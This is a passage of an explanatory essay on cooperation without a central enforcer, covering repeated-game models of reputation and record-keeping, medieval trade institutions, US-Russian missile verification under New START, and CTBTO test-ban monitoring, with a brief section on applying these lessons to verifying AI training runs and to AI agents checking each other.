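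Milgrom and colleagues call their model a stylization. They acknowledge that the fairs imprisoned merchants caught cheating on the spot, and they are mainly concerned with merchants who had already left. But the counts dealt with offences abroad too. When people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants in Italy in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants from his fairs unless the victims received compensation. Exclusion was a real sanction, but here a ruler threatened it, so traders did not have to organise a boycott themselves. Nicholas Almendares's 2025 review for Truth on the Market, *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some research questions whether the law merchant, which private judges supposedly applied across Europe, ever existed as a legal code.

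Edwards and Ogilvie also re-examined the Maghribi traders in a 2012 article. They argued that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders combined informal pressure with lawsuits, much as other medieval merchants did. Greif replied the same year that many of the lawsuits they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, and that courts played only a marginal role in keeping overseas agents honest. The traders' letters may not settle the matter, because if the threat of exclusion worked, there would have been few exclusions to write about.

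Neither case is clear evidence of mutual checking without a superior enforcer, because the fairs had one and the Maghribi traders may have had one available. The model of the judge still shows that a record can work with little information in it, provided that whoever keeps it is honest.

### Retaliation that spreads from partner to partner

In theory, a community can sustain cooperation without any records, even if its members can't recognise each other. Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed this in the early 1990s using contagion strategies, in which players cooperate until a partner cheats them and then cheat everyone they meet. Their new partners start to cheat as well, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the player who started it.

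The spread is fast because the number of affected players roughly doubles each round at first. If 1,000 players meet in random pairs, a single act of cheating affects most of them after about ten rounds and nearly all after about thirteen. A player with a discount factor of 0.99 cares about roughly the next hundred rounds, so the threat is severe. Wolitzky explains that the required patience rises very slowly, with the logarithm of the group's size.

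A patient player who has just met a cheat, however, may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread of cheating. Ellison solves this by making the punishment milder. For example, the whole group might start cooperating again on a public random signal. The punishment can then be just severe enough to deter the first act of cheating, while players still prefer to join in once cheating has begun. The restarts also let the group recover from an occasional mistake.

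In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019) prove a much more general result, that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes without records or any communication, even cheap talk. Taken at face value, these theorems show that mutual checking does not always need a shared record.

### A few permanent cheats

Contagion works only if every player is willing to cooperate. Ellison warned that it would fail if even one player were "crazy" and always cheated. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that other strategies have the same problem. If each member of a large anonymous group has a small fixed chance of being a permanent cheat, no strategy can sustain more than a negligible amount of cooperation, however patient the others are.

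For the proof, suppose there are 1,000 players, each with an independent 5% chance of being a permanent cheat, so there are 50 on average. Now suppose an ordinary player cheats in every round. If there are 50 permanent cheats, the group behaves exactly as it would if there were 51 and this player had followed the agreed strategy.

But 50 and 51 are almost equally likely, at about 5.8% and 5.7%. The group can't react strongly to the extra cheat without also reacting strongly to ordinary variation in the number of permanent cheats. In this example, one player's switch to permanent cheating changes the probability of any given reaction by at most about six percentage points. This maximum falls towards zero as the group grows.

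An ordinary player can therefore earn almost as much as a permanent cheat by imitating one. In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by switching strategies, so ordinary players must earn nearly as much as permanent cheats. They could not if they often cooperated, because nobody can tell the two kinds of player apart, so both meet the same mix of partners, and the cheat does better in every encounter. Ordinary players must therefore cheat almost all the time too.

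More patience doesn't help, because the argument covers everything the group might do in the future. But the argument depends on uncertainty about the number of permanent cheats. If the group has only one on average, a single player's switch can change the probability of a reaction by about 37 percentage points, so the limit on cooperation is much weaker. If all 1,000 players were AI agents with identical flaws, either all or none would be permanent cheats, and the proof would set no limit. The theorem is most relevant to a mixed population in which faults or hostile operators affect some agents independently of others.

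### Partners who recognise each other but rarely meet

Real traders usually know whom they are dealing with, so they can punish a cheat without punishing everybody else. This is enough to deter cheating if each pair meets often, because each pair can then treat its dealings as separate from those of the rest of the group.

The threat of losing one partner's future cooperation isn't enough to deter cheating among 1,000 players with a discount factor of 0.99. Their effective horizon is about 100 rounds, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, but a given pair meets only once in 999 rounds on average. If cooperation earns 1 per meeting, all future cooperation with one partner is worth only about 0.1 today, so a player who can gain an extra 0.5 by cheating that partner will do so. For this threat alone to deter cheating, the discount factor would have to be at least about 0.998.

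Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, prove that third parties can't enforce cooperation if players learn only what their own partners do. Players who always cheat again make collective punishment ineffective, so the group has to keep track of individuals. But each encounter gives a player only one bit of information, whether the partner cooperated or cheated. Players could encode news about others in their actions, as the firms in Sugaya's theorem on private monitoring do, but they can still send only one bit per round.

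The information a group needs to keep track of N players grows in proportion to N. Tracking 1,000 players takes something like 1,000 rounds of coded actions. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.99, a reward or punishment 1,000 rounds away is worth about 0.00004 of its full value now, which is too little to deter anyone. Cooperation disappears as (1 − δ)N becomes large, and here it equals 10. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, so it doesn't establish that 10 is large enough to rule out all cooperation, but it explains why the problem gets worse as a community grows.

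A fixed amount of extra information doesn't change this result. For instance, letting players see the latest actions of ten random members each round isn't enough if the group is large enough. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) reaches a related conclusion using differential privacy, a standard from computer science. A signal meets this standard if a change in one person's behavior barely affects the probability of any outcome. When all signals are private enough and the discount factor is fixed, players behave almost as if each round were the only one. Aggregate statistics that protect each member's privacy well are therefore a poor basis for mutual checking.

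Spot checks can deter cheating at a given group size if everyone sees the results. Wolitzky describes monitoring in which the group perfectly observes a random sample of players each round. Suppose the group checks 10 of the 1,000 players, and everyone permanently refuses to cooperate with a player caught cheating. Each act then has a 1% chance of exposure. If we ignore the permanent cheats, the formula for imperfect detection, g/(g + q), gives a threshold discount factor of 0.5/0.51, or about 0.98, so players with a discount factor of 0.99 would cooperate. A shared record can therefore be very incomplete and still deter cheating, although the number of checks has to grow with the group.

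### Gossip in place of a central record

Allowing players to talk before each encounter changes the result. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a simple scheme in which each player keeps a blacklist of everyone they believe has cheated an ordinary player. Partners share their lists when they meet, and then cheat anyone who is on them. News of an offence can reach nearly all of the 1,000 players within a few dozen rounds, because the number who know about it also grows exponentially. Contagion spreads just as quickly, but with blacklists players also learn who cheated, so the others can continue to cooperate.

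When players can talk to each other, the relevant quantity is (1 − δ) log N instead of (1 − δ)N. For 1,000 players (N) and a discount factor (δ) of 0.99, it falls from 10 to about 0.07. The fall is so large because two players can exchange as much information as they like in one meeting, including an opinion on every other member.

Simple blacklisting isn't quite an equilibrium. If most of the group happened to be permanent cheats, the few ordinary players would have little cooperation to lose and might start cheating too. This is unlikely, but even the possibility can undermine cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore construct a more elaborate equilibrium, in which players cooperate only after learning through conversation that enough of the others are ordinary. They also show that players can have enough reason to report honestly.

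With gossip, players keep their own lists, can't inspect anyone else's at will, and may learn of an offence at different times, so they have no shared record in the strict sense. Under the conditions of the theorem, gossip can do much the same job, which makes it the strongest theoretical alternative to a central log. But the group still has to collect and circulate a large amount of information about individuals.

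Some communities need less information because members vouch for each other. Wolitzky describes a study of informal lending in two shantytown communities in Lima, each with several hundred residents. In its model, a lender will trust a stranger if a chain of friends connects them, because a default would destroy the friendships along the chain. The weakest friendship limits how large a loan the chain can secure. The survey data supported this prediction and another, that direct and indirect links matter about equally. This kind of lending needs no general record of borrowers' conduct, but it works only for people connected by a chain of valuable relationships.

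Information isn't always enough to sustain cooperation either. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) studies groups that can identify individuals but contain some members who never contribute to a common good. Voluntary contributions are impossible in large groups of this kind, even if the group can pay contributors, but become possible if it can penalise those who refuse.

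### What the record has to contain

Suppose A cheats someone, and B later punishes A by refusing to cooperate. If the record lists only each agent's own actions, B gets the same bad mark as A, so later partners can't tell that B was enforcing the rules.

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) calls a record of a player's own actions first-order. A second-order record also shows what each partner did to that player. Later partners can therefore excuse a player who acted against a partner who was also not cooperating.

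With first-order records, punishment can spread uncontrollably. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, explain this with a rule under which players with too many bad marks lose everyone's cooperation. To deter cheating that gains an extra g, each bad mark must on average turn about g future encounters from cooperation into mutual cheating. Each of those encounters also adds a bad mark to the partner's record. If g is 0.5, one bad mark leads on average to half a mark for others, then a quarter, and the damage dies out. If g is 1 or more, each mark leads on average to at least one more, and cooperation collapses.

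Players whose records are close to the limit can remedy this by cooperating with everyone, including cheats. They accept a loss to avoid another bad mark, which keeps the damage from spreading. But this works only if cheating is sufficiently more attractive against a cheat than against a cooperator. If it is equally or less attractive, first-order records can't support any cooperation in a strict equilibrium, where any player who acted differently would do worse.

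Second-order records, which show what both players did in each encounter, are much more powerful. They let players divide the community into those in good standing and those in bad standing. Two players in good standing cooperate, and either one loses that standing by cheating the other. A player in good standing who refuses to cooperate with one in bad standing keeps that standing. Clark and colleagues show that when players live long and recording errors are rare, such records can sustain any action that gives players more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The records can do this without tracing what a partner had done in earlier encounters.

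A first-order record can be enough if the punishment is one that nobody would want to impose on an honest partner. Refusing to trade seems to qualify, because it hurts a cheat but also means giving up a profit when the partner is honest. The community can then leave every refusal unpunished without inviting abuse, so the record doesn't have to explain why a merchant refused. Boycotts have this advantage over sanctions that benefit the agent imposing them, such as taking a suspected cheat's property.

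Online marketplaces differ in how much of this context they provide. Clark and colleagues class eBay and Amazon Marketplace as first-order systems. Airbnb provides some second-order information, because users can also see the ratings that a potential partner's earlier partners received.

### Erased and invented entries

Even a well-designed record fails if players can edit it. In their 2019 paper, Clark and colleagues prove that if players can see and undo each new entry in their own records, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone always to cheat. As in Pei's model, players have no reason to cooperate to avoid an entry they can erase. If the record counts only offences, they can't earn good entries by cooperating either.

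The result covers the prisoner's dilemma in a population so large that no individual affects the whole, where players meet at random and have only first-order records. It does not cover equilibria in which some players are indifferent between cooperating and cheating. This is why it is more absolute than Pei's theorem, which covers all equilibria and allows some cooperation among players with medium lifespans. Neither result rules out technical protections that make erasing records impossible or easy to detect.

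A player who can add fake good deeds to the record has no reason to do real ones, so the 2019 paper recommends recording only offences. Clark and colleagues cite a study of online book reviews in which rare one-star reviews strongly influenced customers. The study's explanation was that an author can easily post any number of five-star reviews but can't stop other people from posting bad ones.

Counting offences works best when the record contains no errors. Pei shows that full cooperation is possible if every entry accurately reflects what a player did and players can add entries but not remove them. Players can sustain it by refusing to cooperate with anyone who has a single offence on record. But if honest acts sometimes produce bad entries, sufficiently long-lived players again cheat almost all the time. In these models, players can tamper only with their own records. If rivals could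 post false accusations about each other, a list of offences would be an obvious target.

### Honest reports from people who meet once

Most records depend on victims to report cheating, but a victim who will never meet the cheat again gains little by reporting it. In the model of the Champagne fairs, victims complain because they can collect damages. Buyers on eBay had no such reward, and until 2008 they also risked retaliation from the seller.

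Wolitzky reports that buyers' and sellers' ratings were highly correlated, but this alone doesn't prove retaliation, since both parties to a failed sale may have honest complaints. The timing of sellers' ratings is stronger evidence, because it suggests that sellers were using their ratings as a threat.

The 2008 change removed the threat, but eBay also gave up its record of buyers' conduct. That may be acceptable in a market where sellers have most of the opportunities to cheat. Where both sides can do serious harm, a community would need another way to protect honest reporting, such as keeping each side's report sealed until both have been submitted.

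## How the United States and Russia monitored missile limits

The United States and the Soviet Union had no higher authority to answer to when they began to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, unlike sellers on eBay, who answer to the company, or merchants at the Champagne fairs, who answered to the count. If one side cheated, the other could only complain, leave the treaty or build more weapons. The two countries still checked each other for more than fifty years, with Russia later taking the Soviet Union's place. They started with their own intelligence, gradually built a detailed shared record, and then lost it between 2020 and 2026.

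### Private evidence

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at their current numbers, with inspectors on each other's territory. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that the Soviet Union refused, and that American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors in American factories. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an agreement in 1972 because American satellites could by then count Soviet missile silos and submarines. The satellites couldn't reliably count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead.

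Diplomats call a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts its "national technical means". In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately hide weapons from them. The agreement protected each side's private monitoring but did not replace it with a shared record. Each government kept its own records on the other, which the other could not read.

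Satellites revealed less about what a missile could do. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration back to its engineers, and American listening posts recorded these signals, known as telemetry. Analysts used them to estimate how much weight a missile could carry and how many warheads it released, both of which the SALT II treaty of 1979 restricted. Soviet engineers encrypted part of the telemetry. SALT II allowed this except where it impeded verification, so the Americans had to argue that they needed the signals they couldn't read. When they complained, Soviet officials asked which signals they meant, but the Americans wouldn't say because the answer would have revealed what their equipment could pick up. Coe and Vaynman mention research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this kind of dilemma, in which disclosing evidence of cheating may make it harder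 for a state to detect cheating later.

Private evidence could also establish the facts without settling the dispute. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, new radars for early warning of missile attack had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, which made them less useful for a nationwide missile defence. This one was far inland and faced across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. Satellite photographs showed the radar's location and direction, but not its purpose, and no court could decide who was right. Like the two buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model, the governments observed the same thing but lacked a common verdict. The argument ended only in 1989, when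 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

### Building a shared record

SALT II included an agreed count of each side's weapons, but the US Senate never approved the treaty. Monitoring changed with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles that travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellites by moving at night. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Coe and Vaynman describe how American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American work on radar and stealth technology. The officials nicknamed the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a cereal factory.

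The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The two had identical first stages, so American inspectors at the factory gate used a scanner to measure the second stage without opening the canister. They could tell whether a banned missile was leaving but learned little about the permitted one. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed.

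The most developed version of this system was New START, which came into force in February 2011. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each government had to maintain a database for the other, listing the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. The two governments updated the data every six months and notified each other of changes in between, for example when they moved a missile or put it into storage.

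Each side could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. The governments also held exhibitions, where one side showed the other a type of weapon so that inspectors would recognise it. Early exhibitions covered a Russian mobile missile, two American bombers and an American submarine, according to the U.S. State Department. Each side also had to give the other recordings of its telemetry, the signals they had argued over under SALT II, for up to five test launches a year.

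The Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body, was supposed to meet at least twice a year to deal with problems. The two countries could argue their disputes there, but the commission could not impose a decision on either of them. In 2018, for instance, Russia objected to how the United States had reconfigured some submarine launchers and bombers.

The Arms Control Association reported that by February 2018 the two sides had exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, or nearly six a day, and conducted 252 inspections. Each side was allowed 18 inspections a year, which comes to 252 for both over seven years, so they apparently used all of them.

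Both governments could read this record, and each knew that the other could. By design, it left out warheads in storage and counted each bomber as one warhead, even though some could carry 16 to 20. Each government kept some control over the record because it wrote the entries about its own forces and could stop sending them. But it could not alter the copy it had already sent, and inspections made forgery risky.

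### How the entries checked each other

Suppose Russia declares that a base has nine mobile missiles with four warheads each, or 36 warheads in all. It then sends a tenth missile there from its factory at Votkinsk. Russia has to notify the United States 48 hours before the missile leaves the factory and again when it arrives. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that the advance notice gives American satellites a chance to watch. The United States can now expect to find ten missiles and 40 warheads at the base.

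Some weeks later, American inspectors arrive at short notice. Their hosts must declare how many warheads each missile at the base carries. The inspectors pick one missile and count its warheads. The hosts may cover the warheads to hide their design, but the number must remain visible.

A lie would now conflict with another record or observation. If Russia hadn't reported the tenth missile, a satellite might have detected it being moved, or inspectors might have found an identifier that wasn't in the database. If the chosen missile carried five warheads, both the list at the base and the total of 40 would be false. Russia could falsify all its own entries consistently, but the inspectors chose which missile to open.

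Inspections of this kind are much better at catching large violations than small ones. Suppose a country has 300 deployed missiles and secretly adds a warhead to 60 of them. If inspectors choose ten missiles at random over a year, they have an 89% chance of finding at least one with an extra warhead. If only six missiles have an extra warhead, the chance is about 18%. Spot checks can therefore make militarily significant cheating risky, even though they don't ensure that every declaration is exact.

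### How the record came to an end

The two governments agreed to stop inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia barred American inspectors that August, complaining that its own inspectors didn't have equal access. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the commission. On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* notes that he cited American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the limits on weapons but stopped sending data and notifications.

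The United States called the suspension illegal and responded by withholding its own data update in March. In June it stopped sending most notifications and telemetry and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The sanction available to the United States was to withhold information too, which left both sides knowing less. Both sides exempted launch notices. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the United States would still announce launches of long-range missiles, and an American official quoted by the Exchange Monitor expected launch notices to continue under a separate 1988 agreement. Without such notices, one side might mistake a test for an attack.

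New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov then told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. An American official said that month that he knew of no informal agreement to keep to the limits.

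The two governments haven't agreed on a replacement. In September, a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump wanted China to take part. On 19 November the presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

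### What satellites could still show

Losing the record made the American government less sure that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. In January 2023, after almost three years without inspections, the State Department thought that Russia had probably been under the limit at the end of 2022. The department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia didn't go far beyond the treaty's limits in 2024, but adds that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The department could support its judgement about a large excess with national technical means, but couldn't use them to determine whether there had been a small one. It acknowledges that data and inspections wouldn't have removed all doubt about the exact number either.

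Satellites can photograph a silo, but they can't count the warheads inside a closed missile. Both countries keep spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could double the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800 and realistically add another 400 to 500 on submarines. Russia could add roughly 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Both could also put hundreds of weapons on bombers within days or weeks. If they added as many warheads as possible, each arsenal could nearly double. This is unlikely. Submarines would also have to return to port in turn over many months, which would give the other side some warning. But planners who can no longer check the numbers may assume the worst and add warheads themselves.

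### Three years of restraint without data

Russia withheld its data for almost three years before the treaty expired, and the United States reported no large violation during that time. Two rivals can apparently restrain themselves without a shared record if their private monitoring is good enough. The stable limits on launchers under SALT also support this conclusion.

But it is hard to tell how much of this restraint depended on monitoring. Both countries had planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits, and such plans take years to change. They also had twelve years of data. A list of silos and submarines doesn't go out of date quickly, so American analysts were still benefiting from the old record in 2024. The treaty also remained in force, at least in the American view.

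Russia stopped sharing data because relations had already broken down over Ukraine, so the loss of the record did not cause the hostility that now threatens the limits. If both arsenals grow, China's nuclear build-up and American plans for missile defence could also explain the growth. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) cites a Pentagon assessment that China may have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Too little time has passed since the treaty expired to reveal much, particularly as neither side has to publish its numbers any more.

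The narrower finding about accuracy is better supported. Private monitoring was enough to rule out large violations, but the United States became less certain about small ones once the exchanges stopped. Whether private monitoring is good enough depends on how much damage a small violation can do. Neither side gains much from 20 extra warheads when both have more than a thousand.

### Why rivals refuse to be transparent

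Shared records of this quality are unusual. Coe and Vaynman note that most countries arm without any agreed limits, although weapons are enormously expensive and rivals could save money by agreeing to build fewer. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a country could always let the other side inspect whatever it wanted. They argue that another obstacle is what inspectors learn besides whether banned weapons are present, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

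Their model has two states. B may secretly invest in weapons, and A wants to prevent this. In each round A either takes some costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest. A sometimes misses an investment but never sees one that didn't happen. B will comply if

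δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. An investment costs k and produces weapons with probability λ, and G is how much better off B would be with those weapons than if A caught and punished it. S, on the left, is the total A and B save by having an agreement, all of which A could offer B as a reward. B loses the reward if the investment succeeds, because A then sees the weapons, or if the investment fails but A detects it, which happens with probability τ. As before, δ is the discount factor.

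For example, suppose the dispute is worth 1 per round, or 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. If they fought now, A could expect 6 and B 3.5, so an agreement saves 0.5. Once armed, B could expect 8 from a fight. Each investment in arming costs 0.5 and has a one in five chance of success. B's expected net gain from investing is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.5 − 0.5 = 0.31, and A needs at least a 61% chance of detecting an investment to deter it.

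If A's satellites would detect only 40% of investments, B has to admit inspectors. But if their visits raise what A could expect from a fight from 6 to more than about 6.16, no agreement can hold, because B would have to give A so large a share to prevent an attack that B would do better to expel the inspectors and arm openly. If inspections didn't improve A's prospects in a fight, the two could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could allow more monitoring.

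Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors even though it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Many of the visits it blocked were to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled his personal security. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. Iraq therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out, but American officials took its behaviour as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

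Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty, but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in plain view, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have told what they were making. Britain opposed inspections because they would have exposed how few military supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

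In their Cold War cases, Coe and Vaynman compare the failed freeze of 1964 with SALT, and the failed INF talks of the early 1980s with the INF treaty of 1987. Better satellites made inspections unnecessary for SALT. For the 1987 treaty, narrower inspections made the risk acceptable, and Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and disorganisation.

The three cases fit the theory well, but they are historical reconstructions, not controlled tests. In the INF case, the inspection methods changed at about the same time as the Soviet leadership, so the two causes are hard to separate. The Iraqi case depends on the claim that thorough enough inspections could have satisfied the United States. Coe and Vaynman support this claim by noting that American investigators established the truth after the invasion, but by then the government that had obstructed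 inspectors was gone.

They suggest that a neutral monitor could ease the problem by reporting only whether a country had complied, as international bodies try to do for nuclear tests and materials. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, and the case of the United Nations inspectors in Iraq shows how one side might infiltrate it.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article for the security magazine War on the Rocks, Mark Daley applies this theory to AI. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above a certain size. Companies would keep records of how they used their chips, and a joint body would compare the records with chip inventories and other evidence.

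Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are fairly easy to find. But the same data centre may also serve military programmes or intelligence agencies, and records of its use could reveal how a leading company works. As AI improves, it gets better at spotting forbidden runs and also at extracting secrets from harmless-looking data. A country therefore has to consider what its rival might infer from the stored records using future tools.

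Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that governments decide politically how much uncertainty they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number followed from the science of detecting explosions. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

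In Daley's view, fear of spying leads a country to share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He proposes monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the monitored country check what they collected. The INF scanner did something similar at one factory gate. Some computer hardware may be able to do this for AI, but Daley considers it unproven against a determined state.

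He thinks the methods of arms control carry over to AI better than its strategic setting does. The United States and Russia could accept limits partly because each could still destroy the other. A country that expects a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance has much less reason to warn its rivals of what it is doing. The size of a training run is also a poor long-term measure of what a model can do, since better methods achieve more with the same computation and models can gain abilities from extra computation during use. If monitors detect a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model, they are too late to prevent anything.

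AI agents that check each other would face the same trade-off that Daley describes for governments monitoring companies. An agent that opened its full logs to its rivals might show them how to outcompete or attack it, so it could have a legitimate reason to refuse. Records of agents would also be harder to keep current. American analysts could use old missile data for years because silos don't move and missiles take a long time to build, but software can move to another machine in minutes. A list of agents and their locations might be out of date before anyone had checked it.

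## International monitoring of nuclear tests and nuclear material

Russia could cut off the New START record by withholding its own data. An international body can reduce this risk by gathering evidence itself, or by checking what governments declare and keeping its own copy. International bodies maintain two such records for nuclear weapons. One contains readings from sensors around the world, which all governments that have signed the nuclear test ban can receive. The other is an inventory of nuclear material held by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. The agency keeps most of that inventory confidential.

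### Sensors for nuclear explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a network that will have 337 facilities when complete. It had certified 307 of them by February 2026, according to the *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). Seismometers measure vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. These instruments can locate an explosion, but only radioactive debris proves that it was nuclear, so other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

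Many stations are in countries whose own tests they might reveal, and local institutions usually run the stations. To prevent forgery, a station signs its data digitally. It computes the signature from the data and a secret key. Any government can check the signature with a matching public key but can't produce a valid one itself. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recommended public keys for treaties with many members. If all the members shared one secret key, any government that could check the data could also forge it.

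Signing data doesn't protect the sensor that produces it, so Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* also proposed tamper protection for the sensors and signatures on commands sent to the stations. A host country can still cut a station off, but others will notice the gap if the station normally transmits continuously. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that the US State Department accused China in 2020 of blocking access to its sensors. The CTBTO said at the time that data from China's five certified stations had arrived continuously since August 2019, after an interruption that began in 2018.

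The stations send their data to a common centre in Vienna, which passes them on to member states. The total traffic is more than 30 gigabytes a day, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Governments receive the raw data and bulletins listing the time, place and strength of each event, but the treaty leaves them to decide what the event was. They therefore share a record that no tester can easily alter alone, but nobody issues a common verdict on it. Sudakov (2025) of the CTBTO warns that losing the main computer centre in Vienna would severely disrupt the delivery of data.

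The network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, when it had little more than half its stations. Data from 22 of them contributed to the centre's seismic estimate, which put the explosion at about 27 seconds after 01:35 GMT and its magnitude at about 4.1, as listed in *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021). Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas, which wind models traced back to North Korea. The network also detected the country's five later tests. North Korea announced all six, so the network's record was never needed to prove a test that the country denied.

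### The dispute over 22 June 2020

That situation arose in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground chamber so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock as seismic waves.

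Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. Eleven days later, after the United States had given an exact time, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 GMT. His statements are compatible because the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The data alone could not establish what caused them.

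The American case relied on the same network. According to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan. He placed its source at Lop Nur, China's old test site, and said it was probably an explosion, unlike mining blasts or earthquakes. The positions Floyd gave are about 60 km apart and roughly 100 km from the test site, but position estimates are uncertain for such a weak signal. The ground motion was about twenty times weaker than in North Korea's 2006 test, if the two magnitudes are directly comparable.

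An explosion pushes rock outward and mainly produces compressional waves, whereas an earthquake slides rock sideways and usually produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, independently examined the Makanchi signal and found relatively strong compressional waves. But it cautioned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially in data from a single station, and said it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

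Honest governments could also draw different conclusions from this signal. Suppose they all agree that an explosion is ten times as likely as an earthquake to produce such a signal. A government that had given an explosion a 50% chance beforehand would now give it about 91%, while one that had given it 5% would now give it about 34%. Even certainty about an explosion wouldn't establish that it was nuclear.

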